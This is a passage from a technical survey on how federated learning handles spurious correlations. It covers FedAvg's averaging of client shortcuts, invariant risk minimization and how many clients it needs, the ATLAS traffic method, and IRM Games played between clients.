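| Colored Fashion MNIST | 83.5 | 20.1 | 86.2 | 13.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 12.6 | 85.4 | 13.1 |

The Colored MNIST scores almost exactly match the 85% and 10% from the calculation. The slightly better FedAvg score at the unseen client means little, since it varied by 4.3 points between runs. Methods that train the clients as players in a game reached 64% to 68% at that client, so the networks could learn the digits' shapes. However, Gupta and colleagues deliberately made colour more reliable than shape on average, so the benchmark shows what FedAvg does in that case but not how common the case is.

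### When shortcuts cancel

If a model cannot tell the clients apart, only the average agreement between colour and label across clients matters. The model follows shape when that average is between 25% and 75%, colour when it is above 75%, and the opposite of colour when it is below 25%.

If client B's colours instead agree with the label in only 10% of pictures, the average agreement is 50%, the weight on colour is $\ln 1=0$, and the pooled model scores 75% at every client by using shape. Averaging also reduces the weight on a shortcut found at a single client. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at one client in ten and 50% of the time at the other nine, the average is 54% and the weight is only 0.16.

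*FuseFL* considers this situation when it argues that repeated averaging keeps the features clients share and removes those specific to one client. In its example, Alice photographs birds in forests and Bob photographs them by the sea. Each would train a model that recognises the scenery, and averaging over many rounds is supposed to keep only the features of the birds. The argument is sound for shortcuts that differ from client to client. But the paper's measurements of what the networks' features retain compare isolated training with its own feature-fusion method, so they do not test FedAvg.

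Cancellation also depends on client size, because FedAvg weights each client by its number of examples. If A holds nine-tenths of the pictures, the 90% and 10% clients no longer cancel out. The weighted average agreement is 82%, the weight on colour is 1.52, and the model's predictions follow colour again.

Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, the paper that introduced FedDiverse, offer a way to measure the difference between a shortcut within clients and one in the federation as a whole. Their score for the link between a label $Y$ and an attribute $C$ is

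$$\Delta_{SC}=\frac{2\,I(Y;C)}{H(Y)+H(C)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information (how much one variable reveals about the other) and $H$ is the entropy (how uncertain a variable is). It runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 when each determines the other. They compute it once on the union of all the data and once as an average over clients. For the original clients A and B the two figures are 0.39 and 0.40. When the clients' colours agree 90% and 10% of the time, the score for the union drops to 0, while the average over clients rises to 0.53. Strong shortcuts at every client are therefore compatible with none in the pooled data.

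Németh and colleagues also tested the unfavourable case. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, and split it over 30 clients, 25 of which had largely the same correlation as the full dataset. With nine randomly chosen clients per round, FedAvg's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 31.7%. FedDiverse changes which models are averaged by picking clients whose data are skewed in different ways, and it raised this accuracy to 46.5%.

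FedAvg reached 87.6% worst-group accuracy on their own version of Colored MNIST, even though colour and label were highly correlated. That score is impossible if a quarter of the labels are random, so digit shape must have predicted the label far more reliably than in Gupta and colleagues' data. If shape agreed with the label 99% of the time, its weight in the worked example would be 4.60, well above any of the colour weights so far.

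Reliability does not explain why models rely on the background in Waterbirds, where the bird itself should determine the label. The log-odds calculation assumes that the model finds shape and colour equally easy to learn, but real networks often learn one much faster. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small network trained in one place. The true label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so the network must combine them to predict it. A third input agrees with the label most of the time and can be read off directly. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly, the remaining errors are too few to push it towards the true rule.

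In the limit of many inputs, the network is right on nearly all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly all the others, even though the true rule is always right. The proof assumes that the shortcut is almost perfect. For weaker shortcuts, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the true rule, without forgetting the shortcut.

### When the image reveals the client

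Even opposite shortcuts may fail to cancel. Return to the clients whose colours agree 90% and 10% of the time, and suppose that each picture also has a mark showing where it came from, such as a border that only A's pictures have. Let $g$ be $+1$ for a picture with A's border and $-1$ otherwise, and let $s$ and $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to which label the shape and the colour suggest. A model that can multiply features reaches the lowest average loss with the score

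$$1.10\,s+2.20\,g\,c.$$

It predicts from the colour at A and from the reversed colour at B, and it scores 90% at both, compared with 75% for shape. A linear model without the product $gc$ could not do this, but a neural network can. Accuracy is only 10% at an unseen client whose pictures have A's border and whose colours agree with the label 10% of the time.

The cancellation argument therefore works only if the input hides the client's identity or the model is too simple to use it. Neither condition holds for chest X-rays, where networks can recognise the hospital almost perfectly. A network still might not learn such a combined rule, which may be harder to find than shape, but a federation can't count on clients' opposite shortcuts cancelling out.

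### One local step and several

When all clients take part and each takes a single gradient step on all its data, federated training is equivalent to training on the pooled data, because $\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\nabla F_k=\nabla f$. FedSGD therefore cannot avoid relying on colour any better than pooled training does. McMahan and colleagues note that the gradient is still correct on average if the server samples clients at random, so sampling adds noise without changing the objective.

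Several local steps do change the target. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, works out by how much for quadratic losses, whose graphs are parabolas. Suppose that a model has a single weight, that client $k$ would choose the value $m_k$ by itself, and that its loss has curvature $h_k$ (how steeply the loss rises away from $m_k$). In this case Wang's formula says that after many rounds of $K$ local steps each, FedAvg settles at

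$$\frac{\sum_k p_k\,r_k\,m_k}{\sum_k p_k\,r_k},\qquad r_k=1-(1-\eta h_k)^K,$$

where $p_k$ is the client's share of the average. For $K=1$, $r_k$ is proportional to $h_k$ and the result is the pooled optimum. As $K$ grows, every $r_k$ approaches 1 and the result becomes the plain average of the clients' own optima. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) also derives the end point for quadratic losses and likewise finds the pooled optimum at $K=1$. According to *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024), more local steps speed up convergence and add to the error, which for quadratic losses comes only from the differences between clients.

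Wang also gives the exact size of the worst case. Let all curvatures lie between $\mu$ and $L$, and let the heterogeneity be the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the pooled optimum. Let $\chi$ be a limit on how unevenly curved the averaged problem may be, where a smaller $\chi$ means fewer rounds of communication. The largest possible distance from the pooled optimum, per unit of heterogeneity, is at least

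$$\frac{L-\mu\chi}{2\mu L\sqrt{\chi}},$$

and ordinary local gradient steps attain this bound if they are small enough. With $\mu=1$ and $L=10$, the distance is zero at $\chi=10$, which corresponds to one local step, and 0.45 at $\chi=1$, which corresponds to averaging fully trained models.

The loss in the shape-and-colour example is not quadratic, but the two extremes of local training are easy to calculate. With one local step per round, the model reaches the same weight on colour as it would if trained on the pooled data. If each client instead trains to convergence alone and the server averages the models once, colour's weight is the average of the clients' log-odds. Shape's weight is 1.10 in both cases, so when shape and colour disagree, the model follows colour if colour's weight is above 1.10.

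| How often colour agrees with the label | Colour weight, pooled training | Colour weight, average of fully trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% at A, 80% at B | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| 90% at A, 10% at B | 0 | 0 |
| 99% at A, 45% at B | 0.94 | 2.20 |
| 85% at nine clients, 0.1% at a tenth | 1.18 | 0.87 |

For the original clients, local training makes little difference. In the third row it creates a shortcut that pooled training would have avoided, because A's model relies so heavily on colour that it outweighs B's in the average. In the last row it removes a shortcut. Since the effect can go either way, local training is not a remedy, and neither are corrections for client drift. Wang notes that SCAFFOLD and FedSplit, two methods that correct the clients' steps, recover the optimum of the average loss, and in the first row that optimum is the model that follows colour.

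Something similar happens in a real federation built from census data. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, made each of 51 places (the US states and Puerto Rico) a client with 1,000 training records and trained small networks to predict income and other outcomes. They measured the fairness gap, the largest difference between demographic groups in the rate of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome. For income and sex, the average gap was 0.146 when clients trained alone, 0.177 with pooled training and 0.198 with FedAvg. A model that relies on sex to predict income will have a fairness gap, although a fairness gap is not the same as a spurious correlation.

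Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm adds bias of its own. The evidence for that is weak here, because the pooled figure varied by 0.030 between runs, more than the difference between pooled training and FedAvg. The increase over training alone is much clearer, but FedAvg increased the gap in only three of the seven combinations of task and attribute that they report, and reduced it in the other four.

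They also found that in each round, local training lowered the gap at the least biased client and raised it at the most biased client, while averaging did the reverse. Clients with the largest gaps of their own therefore benefited from joining, while those with small gaps tended to lose. In some experiments, about 6% of the parameters carried the bias, and scaling them could bring the gap down to 0.05 while lowering accuracy by 0.6%. The bias was therefore concentrated enough to remove, but averaging had not removed it.

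Changing the order of training can make heterogeneity useful without explicitly comparing clients. In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) study a signal with an invariant part and a spurious part whose strength changes between environments. They prove that training on pooled data learns the invariant part plus the average of the spurious parts. If each training step instead uses data from one environment, and the steps are large, training recovers only the invariant part.

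Averaging the environments and taking them in turn can have opposite effects on the spurious part, because each step multiplies it by a factor that depends on the environment. Suppose the factor is 1.5 in one environment and 0.6 in another. The average factor is 1.05, so a method that averages the environments lets the spurious part grow. Taking the environments in turn multiplies it by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ every two steps, so it shrinks toward zero. This requires the strength of the spurious part to vary a lot compared with its average. In simulations with an average strength of 1, the spurious part began to die away when the strength varied by about 5 in either direction.

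FedAvg with all clients in every round is closer to the pooled method. A server that visited one client at a time would be closer to the sequential one. However, the proof is for a simpler model than the networks hospitals use. Sequential training would not help with the original clients A and B, because colour agrees with the label at both, so both would push its weight up.

### ATLAS and the claim that federation removes confounding

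Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for averaging. Their method for traffic forecasting, ATLAS (July 2026), rests on a causal argument. Environmental conditions $E$, such as weather, public events and rush hours, affect both the past readings $X$ of a road sensor and its future readings $Y$. Some of the link between $X$ and $Y$ therefore exists only because of $E$, which is a *confounder*, a common cause of both. The textbook correction is *back-door adjustment*. It predicts $Y$ separately under each kind of condition $e$ and averages the predictions according to how common each condition is:

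$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_e P(Y\mid X,e)\,P(e).$$

The notation $do(X)$ stands for setting $X$ by intervention, which cuts its link to $E$.

A single client $k$ can only use its own frequencies $P_k(e)$, so its estimate is off by

$$\Delta_k=\sum_e P(Y\mid X,e)\,\big(P_k(e)-P(e)\big).$$

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the error in a client's estimate. A sensor may have no data for some conditions, as when one on a quiet road has never recorded event traffic (missing strata). It may also have recorded conditions in proportions that differ from the overall ones (skewed weights). If the clients' frequencies average to the overall frequencies, $\sum_k w_kP_k(e)=P(e)$, then the errors cancel and the weighted average of the clients' estimates is the correct adjustment, which no client could compute alone.

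The argument holds only if $P(Y\mid X,E)$ is the same at every client, which is not the case when hospitals label scans differently. It also defines the correct answer by the mix of conditions across the participating clients, and a new client may have a different mix. Moreover, a client that fits its data in the ordinary way learns to weight the conditions by $P_k(e\mid X)$, their frequency given the input, rather than by $P_k(e)$, so averaging ordinary client models does not perform the adjustment.

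ATLAS approximates back-door adjustment with a *codebook* of ten *prototypes*, vectors of 64 numbers meant to represent types of conditions. Each client's encoder turns its recent readings into a vector, which the client replaces with a mixture of the most similar prototypes. A decoder then turns the mixture into a forecast. Each client keeps its encoder and decoder and sends the server only its codebook. Because one client's third prototype may correspond to another's seventh, the server matches prototypes by similarity before averaging them. The method follows the back-door adjustment formula only loosely, because its mixture weights depend on the input, whereas the formula uses fixed frequencies.

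The theoretical guarantee is a bound on the remaining error. Each client's matched codebook is $Q^*+\Delta^Q_k$, the ideal codebook plus that client's deviation. The averaged codebook therefore differs from $Q^*$ by $\sum_k w_k\Delta^Q_k$, and the error in the representation is at most a constant times the size of that sum. This follows directly from the definition of $\Delta^Q_k$. The deviations do no harm if they cancel, but the bound gives no reason to expect that they will. If every client's deviation points the same way, the bound allows an error as large as a typical client's.

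In a controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues, federated training kept out a spurious correlation that averaged to zero across clients, but not one with a nonzero average. They used real traffic data from Los Angeles to simulate 30 clients with 2,000 samples each. To the true input they added a spurious variable equal to $c_k$ times the target, plus noise, with $c_k=\bar c+\delta$ for half the clients and $\bar c-\delta$ for the other half. They measured leakage, meaning how much of the shared prototype pointed at the spurious variable, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When the average $\bar c$ was 0, leakage stayed near 0 in federated training however large $\delta$ was, while clients that trained alone leaked more as $\delta$ rose. When $\bar c$ rose from 0 to 1, federated leakage rose with it, roughly in a straight line.

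As in the shape-and-colour result, opposite shortcuts cancel and a shared one stays. The set-up also rules out the failure of cancellation in the border example, because with one shared prototype and two private numbers per client, no client can use the spurious variable with its own sign while keeping the true input. The full ATLAS gives every client a private encoder and decoder, which could make this possible. The injected variable is a by-product of the target, not a common cause, so the experiment tests cancellation but not the back-door argument.

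ATLAS was tested on forecasting the next 12 time steps from the last 12 on five real datasets. Four came from Californian road sensors and one recorded air quality in 184 Chinese cities. ATLAS had the lowest mean absolute error of the ten federated methods on all five. On the Los Angeles data its error was 3.30, compared with 3.54 for the next best federated method and 3.91 for FedAvg, while the best method with pooled data reached 3.05. By root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, ATLAS was best on four of the five.

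Every sensor in these tests had also taken part in training, and the test data were the latest part of its record. The gain over FedAvg may come more from the private encoders and decoders than from removing confounding. When Liu and colleagues made the clients share the encoder, the error on the Los Angeles data rose from 3.30 to 4.09. But private parts alone were not enough, since the error was 5.85 when clients also kept their own codebooks.

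Liu and colleagues also tested the codebook on sensors that had not helped to build it. They trained it on a fraction of the clients, froze it and gave it to the rest, which then trained their encoders and decoders on their own data. When only ten Los Angeles sensors had built the codebook, the others reached a root-mean-square error of 6.98, compared with 9.10 when they trained alone from a random codebook and 6.40 when all sensors trained together. The codebook was clearly reusable, but the new clients trained on their own labelled data, so the test does not show how a model performs at a client that contributed no training data. The equivalent in medicine is a hospital that adapts a shared component to its own labelled scans, not one that installs a finished model.

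More participants did not help either. The distance from the result with all sensors was 0.58 whether 5% or 90% of the sensors had built the codebook, although a codebook of environments should improve as it collects more of them. Liu and colleagues also note that a small set of discrete prototypes may handle continuously changing conditions poorly.

### What a comparison of clients adds

Averaging discards the evidence that colour is spurious in the original example. Trained only on its own data, client A's model would give colour a weight of $\ln 9=2.20$, and client B's would give it $\ln 4=1.39$. Both would give shape a weight of 1.10. The pooled weight of 1.73 on colour is right for neither client and hides the difference between them.

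The clients' gradients cancel too, as they did for ERM in Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example. At the pooled model, the gradient for the weight on colour is $-0.043$ at A and $+0.043$ at B. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the average and, as *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out, ignores whether the environments agree. A server that receives each client's update separately can check whether they agree before it adds them up.

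However, gradients are a less clean signal than finished weights. At the same pooled model, the gradient for shape also has opposite signs at the two clients, $+0.015$ at A and $-0.015$ at B. Shape is equally reliable at both, and the signs differ only because the weight on colour is wrong for each client.

If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time at both clients, each client's model would give it a weight of 1.73, and colour would look as invariant as shape.

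## How many clients are needed, and how different must they be?

In the earlier example, two clients were enough to show that colour was spurious because it was the only spurious feature and its reliability differed between them. With several spurious features, a model can combine them so that the differences between clients cancel and the combination looks invariant.

### Two spurious features at two clients

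Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of two spurious features equals a *strength* times $y$, plus independent noise of variance 1. The strengths are (1, 0.2) at client A and (0.2, 1) at client B. The best classifier adds $2s$ to the log-odds per unit of a feature with strength $s$, so the best weight for the first feature is 2 at A and 0.4 at B, and for the second it is 0.4 at A and 2 at B. Because each feature's best weight differs between the clients, comparing them shows that either feature, used alone, is spurious.

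The normalised sum $S=(X_1+X_2)/\sqrt2$ also has noise with variance 1, and its strength is $1.2/\sqrt2=0.85$ at both clients. The same classifier is therefore optimal at both, so $S$ satisfies IRM's constraint even though it contains only spurious information. If there is also an invariant feature with strength 0.5 everywhere, IRM uses both it and $S$, because that gives the lowest loss at A and B. The table shows how often each classifier fitted to A and B is correct.

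| Client | Strength of $S$ | $S$ alone | $S$ and the invariant feature | Invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | 0.85 | 80% | 84% | 69% |
| Third client, strengths (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 61% | 69% | 69% |
| Unseen client, strengths (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 8% | 17% | 69% |

If the third client joins the training, IRM can rule out the sum of the two features, because the sum's best weight there is 0.57 instead of 1.70. No other combination of the two features has the same strength at all three clients, so IRM is left with the invariant feature. A third client with strengths (0.6, 0.6) would not have helped, because the sum has strength 0.85 there too, as it does at every client whose two strengths add up to 1.2.

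### One more client than spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved the general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the invariant features have the same Gaussian distribution, given the label, in every environment. The strengths of the $d_s$ spurious features form a vector $\mu_e$, and their noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the environment $e$. The learner receives only a linear mixture of all the features, but has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

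A combination of spurious features with weights $p$ looks invariant if its best classifier is the same everywhere, which requires

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with one common value $\tilde\mu$. That is $E$ linear equations in $d_s+1$ unknowns, the entries of $p$ and $\tilde\mu$. As long as $E\le d_s$, there is always a solution other than zero. Each new environment in general removes one dimension of solutions, and at $E=d_s+1$ none is left, barring coincidences like the client at (0.6, 0.6).

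Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the best solution of the IRM problem is the invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_s$. With fewer environments, and linearly independent strength vectors, a representation that keeps $d_s+1-E$ spurious dimensions satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor. With ten hospitals and 100 spurious dimensions, it would keep 91 of them. A predictor that uses *only* spurious features can also outperform the invariant one at the training clients, as $S$ does in the table. The same results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

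The method in *Learning Personalized Causally Invariant Representations for Heterogeneous Federated Clients* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) needs more environments across the whole federation than there are spurious dimensions, so each client can contribute a single environment. Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a chest X-ray has. If scanners, software, staff habits and patient populations leave more than about a hundred independent traces, a typical federation of hospitals is too small to meet this condition. Federations of phones have enough clients, but each phone holds little data.

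### When fewer clients are enough

IRM compares only the best classifiers, and clients also differ in other ways. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, use the spread of the features as well, and prove that a number of environments proportional to $\log d_s$ can suffice. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Divide the training environments into separate groups, one per round.
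2. With one group, find the largest set of feature directions whose variances and correlations, among examples with the same label, match across the group. Discard the other directions.
3. Repeat with a fresh group on the remaining directions, until their number equals the number of invariant features.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

With high probability, each round at least halves the number of spurious directions, so ten rounds are enough to remove about 1,000. Each round needs a fresh group of clients because a spurious direction that happens to match across one group is unlikely to match across the next.

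The proof assumes unlimited data from each environment, Gaussian features, a linear mixture and a known number of invariant features. It also assumes that the spurious features vary and correlate differently in each environment, with some randomness in every direction. Two hospitals with the same scanner would violate this condition, as would clients A and B, whose features have the same noise, so the matching step would not remove $S$. The theorem omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors, so a federation cannot use it to determine whether a round needs three hospitals or thirty.

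Chen and colleagues show that ERM and IRM can still fail in this richer model when $E\le d_s$, so the gain comes from using information that those two methods ignore. In a simulation with 3 to 15 environments, 32 spurious dimensions and 3 invariant ones, the matching methods needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. Under the same assumptions, another algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but Chen and colleagues call it extremely brittle because it depends on the exact form of the data model.

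Two clients can suffice under different assumptions. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study inputs and labels that take finitely many values, with environments that depend on a few parameters through an analytic function (roughly, one whose behaviour in a small region fixes it everywhere). Almost any two environments then have exactly the same invariant representations as the whole family. Finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and a typical pair of clients rules out all the wrong ones. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the continuous features can be combined in infinitely many directions, and for any two clients with equal noise some direction fits both. If the environments vary continuously but not analytically, even infinitely many from one part of the range may not reveal what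 is invariant elsewhere.

### Which differences count

Suppose a federation has a hundred hospitals that differ only in how they divide their patients between two scanner models. At each hospital, the share of ill patients among those with the same features is a weighted average of the shares for the two scanners. If a representation makes those two shares equal, the share is the same at all hundred hospitals. For IRM's constraint, the hundred hospitals therefore count as two environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a similar idea in the invariance method ZIN, which treats all training environments as mixtures of a limited number of linearly independent "fundamental" ones. Real hospitals also differ in patients and staff, so the true number of environments would lie between the number of scanner models and the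 number of hospitals, or above the number of hospitals if single hospitals contain several environments.

A simple statistical model in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* shows how little the extra hospitals can add. Each scanner model has its own average measurement, scattered around an overall average with variance $\sigma_1^2$. Hospitals scatter around their scanner's average with variance $\sigma_2^2$, and patients around their hospital's with variance $\sigma_3^2$. With $n_1$ scanner models, $n_2$ hospitals for each and $n_3$ patients at each hospital, the average of all the data misses the overall average by a squared error of

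$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_1n_2}+\frac{\sigma_3^2}{n_1n_2n_3}$$

in expectation. If every variance is 1, two scanner models with 50 hospitals each and 1,000 patients per hospital give an error of 0.51. Doubling the number of hospitals lowers it only to 0.505, while spreading the original hundred over four scanner models lowers it to 0.26.

Similar environments can still be useful. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports simulations that add five environments one at a time. The method found the true invariant features more often once the third environment, which differed from the first two, joined. Adding the second, which was identical to the first, may also have helped slightly, partly because the method penalises spurious features more heavily as the number of environments grows. With enough data, the method could sometimes succeed with identical environments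 alone. A pooled regression that ignored the environments benefited little from any of them.

How much the clients differ matters as well as how many there are. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) studies regression in which each environment adds its own disturbances to the variables. The true causal effect is the only invariant solution if the environments include two separate groups and the weighted average of the disturbances in one group dominates that in the other. Nobody has to know which environments belong to which group. Two hospitals could in principle be enough if one has clearly stronger disturbances in every direction.

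Comparing clients cannot expose a shortcut that is the same at all of them, as chest drains may be. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves this for a model in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If that shift is identical everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Invariance also does not single out the causes of the label. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), the label's direct causes still form an invariant set when combined with any variables that are not consequences of the label. This is a problem for a scientist looking for causes but matters little to a hospital that wants stable predictions.

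### Which unseen clients a guarantee covers

Even a perfect invariant predictor for the training clients comes with a guarantee only for some others. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships*, describe the covered clients as *affine combinations* of the $K$ participating ones. Such a client has the distribution $P_\lambda=\sum_c\lambda_cP_c$, where the weights $\lambda_c$ add up to 1 and none is below $-\nu$. With $\nu=0$ these are ordinary mixtures, such as a hospital with 30% of its patients like A's and 70% like B's. A positive $\nu$ allows negative weights, which reach beyond the mixtures. For two possible labels and a loss of at most $M$, the risk at every such client satisfies

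$$R_\lambda(f)\le R(f)+\tilde M\,I(\Phi)+\tilde M\max_{c,c'}\rho\big(P_c(X),P_{c'}(X)\big),\qquad \tilde M=(1+K\nu)M.$$

$R(f)$ is the average risk at the participating clients, which FedAvg already minimises. The *prediction disagreement* $I(\Phi)$ is the largest gap between the predictions of any two clients' best classifiers for the same feature values. It is zero for an invariant representation, and Guo and colleagues' algorithm, FedIIR, is designed to reduce it. The last term contains the total variation distance $\rho$, which measures how different two clients' inputs are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Training cannot change $\rho$ because it depends only on the raw data.

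The original shape-and-colour clients illustrate the bound. Colour matches the label in 90% of one client's pictures and 80% of the other's, and the clients' inputs differ by $\rho=0.05$. A rule based on shape has an average error of 25% and no disagreement, while a rule based on colour has an average error of 15% and a disagreement of 0.1.

| $\nu$ | How often colour is right at the covered clients | Shape rule: true worst error / bound | Colour rule: true worst error / bound |
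|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% to 90% | 25% / 30% | 20% / 30% |
| 1 | 70% to 100% | 25% / 40% | 30% / 60% |
| 7 | 10% to 100% | 25% / 100% | 90% / over 100% |

Among mixtures of the training clients, the bound does not favour shape, and colour is the better rule. Further from those mixtures, the disagreement term distinguishes the two rules, as it should. But once the bound covers the client where colour is right 10% of the time, it guarantees nothing, even for the shape rule.

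For X-rays, the last term is the main weakness. Networks can identify which hospital an image comes from almost without error, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bound is no better than the trivial one, that the loss is at most $M$. An affine combination also cannot contain an image that no participating client could have produced, so the guarantee does not cover a hospital with a new type of scanner for any $\nu$. Negative weights do not help much, because the combined probabilities cannot be negative, and almost nothing can be subtracted when clients' images hardly overlap.

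Adding clients does not widen this range if they come from the same sources. Guo and colleagues split image collections with three to five training domains among increasing numbers of clients. FedAvg's average accuracy on the unseen domain fell from 80.6% with one client per domain to 71.3% with 50 clients. The server still used only three to five clients per round, each with less data, so the drop probably came from slower training rather than a loss of diversity.

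Statistical theory offers a different guarantee, which covers new clients drawn at random from the same population as the participants. *Generalization in Federated Learning* models participation with $K$ pairs of clients, where a coin toss decides which member of each pair takes part. The less the finished model reveals about the tosses, the smaller the possible participation gap. Suppose training satisfies differential privacy at level $\varepsilon'$, which limits how much any participant can influence the result. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.7 or more, the gap is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon'/K}$. With $\varepsilon'=1$, the limit is 0.45 for ten participating hospitals and 0.14 for a hundred. The paper's sharper bounds came closer to the gaps measured in experiments with FedAvg, but they also cover only the average new client.

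### Theoretical failures of IRM

The results above concern the original IRM, but IRMv1, the version people train in practice, can fail even with many clients. Kamath and colleagues show this with two binary features, like shape and colour. Suppose shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time at every client, while colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time at two training clients and 90% of the time at the unseen client. The table gives half the mean squared error. Always predicting zero, halfway between the labels $+1$ and $-1$, would score 0.50.

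| Method | First training client | Second training client | Unseen client |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM in its original form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM because its penalty tests only whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the loss, and a predictor that uses colour can pass this test. In this example the test is a linear equation in how often colour is wrong, so a predictor that passes at two clients where colour is wrong at different rates passes at every client, and adding clients cannot rule it out. Extra clients help only if colour is wrong between about 29% and 71% of the time on average, because the predictor that uses colour then no longer has the lowest training loss.

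All three methods give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so the damage is only to the confidence of the predictions. The damage was also smaller when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of the problem. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM there, and clearly better on the original Colored MNIST.

The problem is harder for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to those of the training clients, and all the features for other inputs. With 100 spurious dimensions, fewer than four training examples in a million need to fall in the second group, so the IRM penalty is nearly zero and the training data don't reveal the problem. At a client whose spurious features are far enough from the training clients', the predictor behaves like ERM, and if the correlations there are reversed,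 it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs. The proof requires a large shift, of more than one standard deviation per spurious dimension on average. It also shows only that such a predictor exists, so training may never find it. Still, more data from the same hospitals would hardly help, and if the hospitals covered the whole range of possible clients, ERM could be expected to do as well as IRM.

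Most of these theorems assume unlimited data at each client. With real samples, the measured correlations differ slightly between clients even for a truly invariant feature, so an exact constraint rules it out. Kamath and colleagues took three clients where shape predicted the wrong label 25% of the time and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour. The only predictor that still satisfied the constraint IRMv1 approximates was one that output zero for every input. A client with 7,500 labelled examples would typically measure such a rate with a random error of half a percentage point, and many hospitals have far fewer examples for a given disease. A moderate penalty tolerates some noise, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its size.

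## How can an invariant predictor be found as a game between clients?

IRMv1 needs a penalty, and the right size for it is unknown. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) introduced IRM Games, a method without a penalty. It treats the training environments as players in a game and searches for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

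### The ensemble game

Each of the $K$ environments has its own classifier $w^e$, and all environments share a representation $\Phi$. Predictions come from the average of the classifiers' output scores, $w^{av}=\frac1K\sum_e w^e$. An environment can change only its own classifier, and it picks the one that gives the average the lowest loss on its own data:

$$w^e\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\ R^e\Big(\tfrac1K\Big[\bar w+\sum_{q\ne e}w^q\Big]\circ\Phi\Big).$$

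This choice is the environment's *best response* to the other classifiers. At a Nash equilibrium, every classifier is a best response to the others. Like IRM, the method looks for the lowest total loss, searching over the representations and their equilibria.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, as they are for linear classifiers. For the main step of the proof, suppose that some classifier $w'$ had a lower loss in environment $e$ than the equilibrium average. Environment $e$ could then switch to $Kw'-\sum_{q\ne e}w^q$, which turns the average into $w'$ and lowers the environment's loss. That contradicts the equilibrium, so the average must be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint.

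The game suits a federation because a client can compute its best response from its own data and the other clients' classifiers, without seeing their data. This computation is ordinary local training, except that the other classifiers also contribute to the prediction. Gupta and colleagues built their federated method, FL Games, on this idea.

One variant of IRM Games trains $\Phi$, and the other fixes it to the identity, so that each classifier works on the raw input. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the fixed variant finds every invariant predictor that any invertible representation allows. But an invertible representation keeps all the information in the input, including the spurious features that IRM is supposed to discard. If colour, for example, is more reliable at one client than at another, no predictor that has access to colour is optimal at both, and the game has no equilibrium.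 What the method learns then depends on how the clients' conflicting updates interact during training.

### One feature and two clients

The smallest version of the game has two clients and one feature. Each client chooses a weight for the feature, and the prediction uses the sum of the two weights. A client's *target* is the sum that minimises its own loss. Each client must keep its weight between −1 and 1. Both weights start at zero, and the clients take turns updating their own.

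| Turn | Targets 0.8 and −0.4: weights of A and B | Total | Targets 0.8 and 0.6: weights of A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8, −1 | −0.2 | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.6 |
| A | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, −0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, −0.4 | 0.6 |

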